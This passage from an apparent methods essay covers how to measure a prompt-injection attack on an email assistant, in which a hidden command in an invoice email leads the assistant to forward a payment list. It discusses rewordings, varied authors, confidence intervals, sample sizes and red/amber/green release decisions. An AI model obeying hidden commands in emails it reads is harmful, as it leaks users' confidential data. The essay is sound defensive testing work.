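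*Reworded versions.* The tester keeps the invoice, words the command in five other ways, and tries each one twice. Two attempts are too few to give a rate for each wording, but the results can show whether success depended on the original phrase. One wording failing twice is weak evidence that it did, since at least one of the five would fail twice 18% of the time even if they all worked on 80% of attempts. Under the same assumption, two or more would fail twice only 1.5% of the time. Rewordings come before new scenarios only because they are quicker to write, and they give little evidence about emails unrelated to invoices.

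*Another author.* A colleague writes five emails without having seen the invoice, and the tester includes all five in the results, even those that never work. The tester could write five more emails instead, but they would probably share habits the tester doesn't notice, such as always putting the command in the last line. Under the planning table's assumptions, the estimated success rate for emails in general has a standard error of 19 points with two attempts at each of five emails, compared with 29 points with ten attempts at one email.

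The company learns the most about emails in general from this addition, which comes fourth only because it takes the most human effort. A company that has already agreed on a written rule, or can check the mail server's log, should do it first.

*More attempts.* Miller's formula for repeated answers shows why these come last. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across scenarios, $K$ attempts at each scenario reduce the variance of the average to

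### Which decisions the number already supports

A rough estimate is good enough for a decision if every plausible value would lead to the same choice. For the invoice, the widest of the usual intervals starts at 44%, and no company would accept its assistant giving away the payment list that often. Under the colleague's stricter rule, the Wilson interval starts at 31%, which leads to the same choice. The company can therefore start fixing the flaw without running another attempt. It can also switch off automatic forwarding in the meantime, warn other users of the same assistant, and reject a supplier's claim that hidden commands never work. If the tester made a mistake, these steps will have wasted a few days' work and caused some inconvenience.

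Certifying the assistant as safe requires stronger evidence, because a wrong answer exposes every customer. Eight successful attacks rule it out, but even ten failed attacks wouldn't have justified it. To rule out a success rate of 1% or more across the emails the assistant will meet, the company would need about 300 attempts with no successes, each using a different email representative of that traffic.

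The rate also doesn't justify ranking the assistant against a competitor, because the invoice might happen to favor one of them. It can't support a forecast of losses, because those also depend on how many such emails arrive. Nor can it support a claim that a particular training method makes models obey hidden commands.

A company can avoid arguing about these uses later by deciding beforehand what it will do for each result. Eldridge and colleagues ask researchers to do this for pilot trials, but warn that rates from small samples are too uncertain for strict pass marks. In one of their examples, researchers wanted at least half of the family medicine groups they contacted to join a pilot, and only 24% did. The researchers took this as a reason to change the plan, not as proof that the main trial was impossible. Many researchers now use a traffic-light system, in which they stop below one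 threshold, go ahead above a higher one, and change the trial first if the result falls in between.

For the email assistant, one confirmed leak in any test could mean red, and the company would fix the flaw before release. No leaks in a few dozen emails could mean amber, with a person approving every outgoing attachment. Green would require no leaks in at least 300 varied emails from several authors. The assistant is rated red after the first confirmed leak with the invoice, and the other nine attempts don't change that rating.
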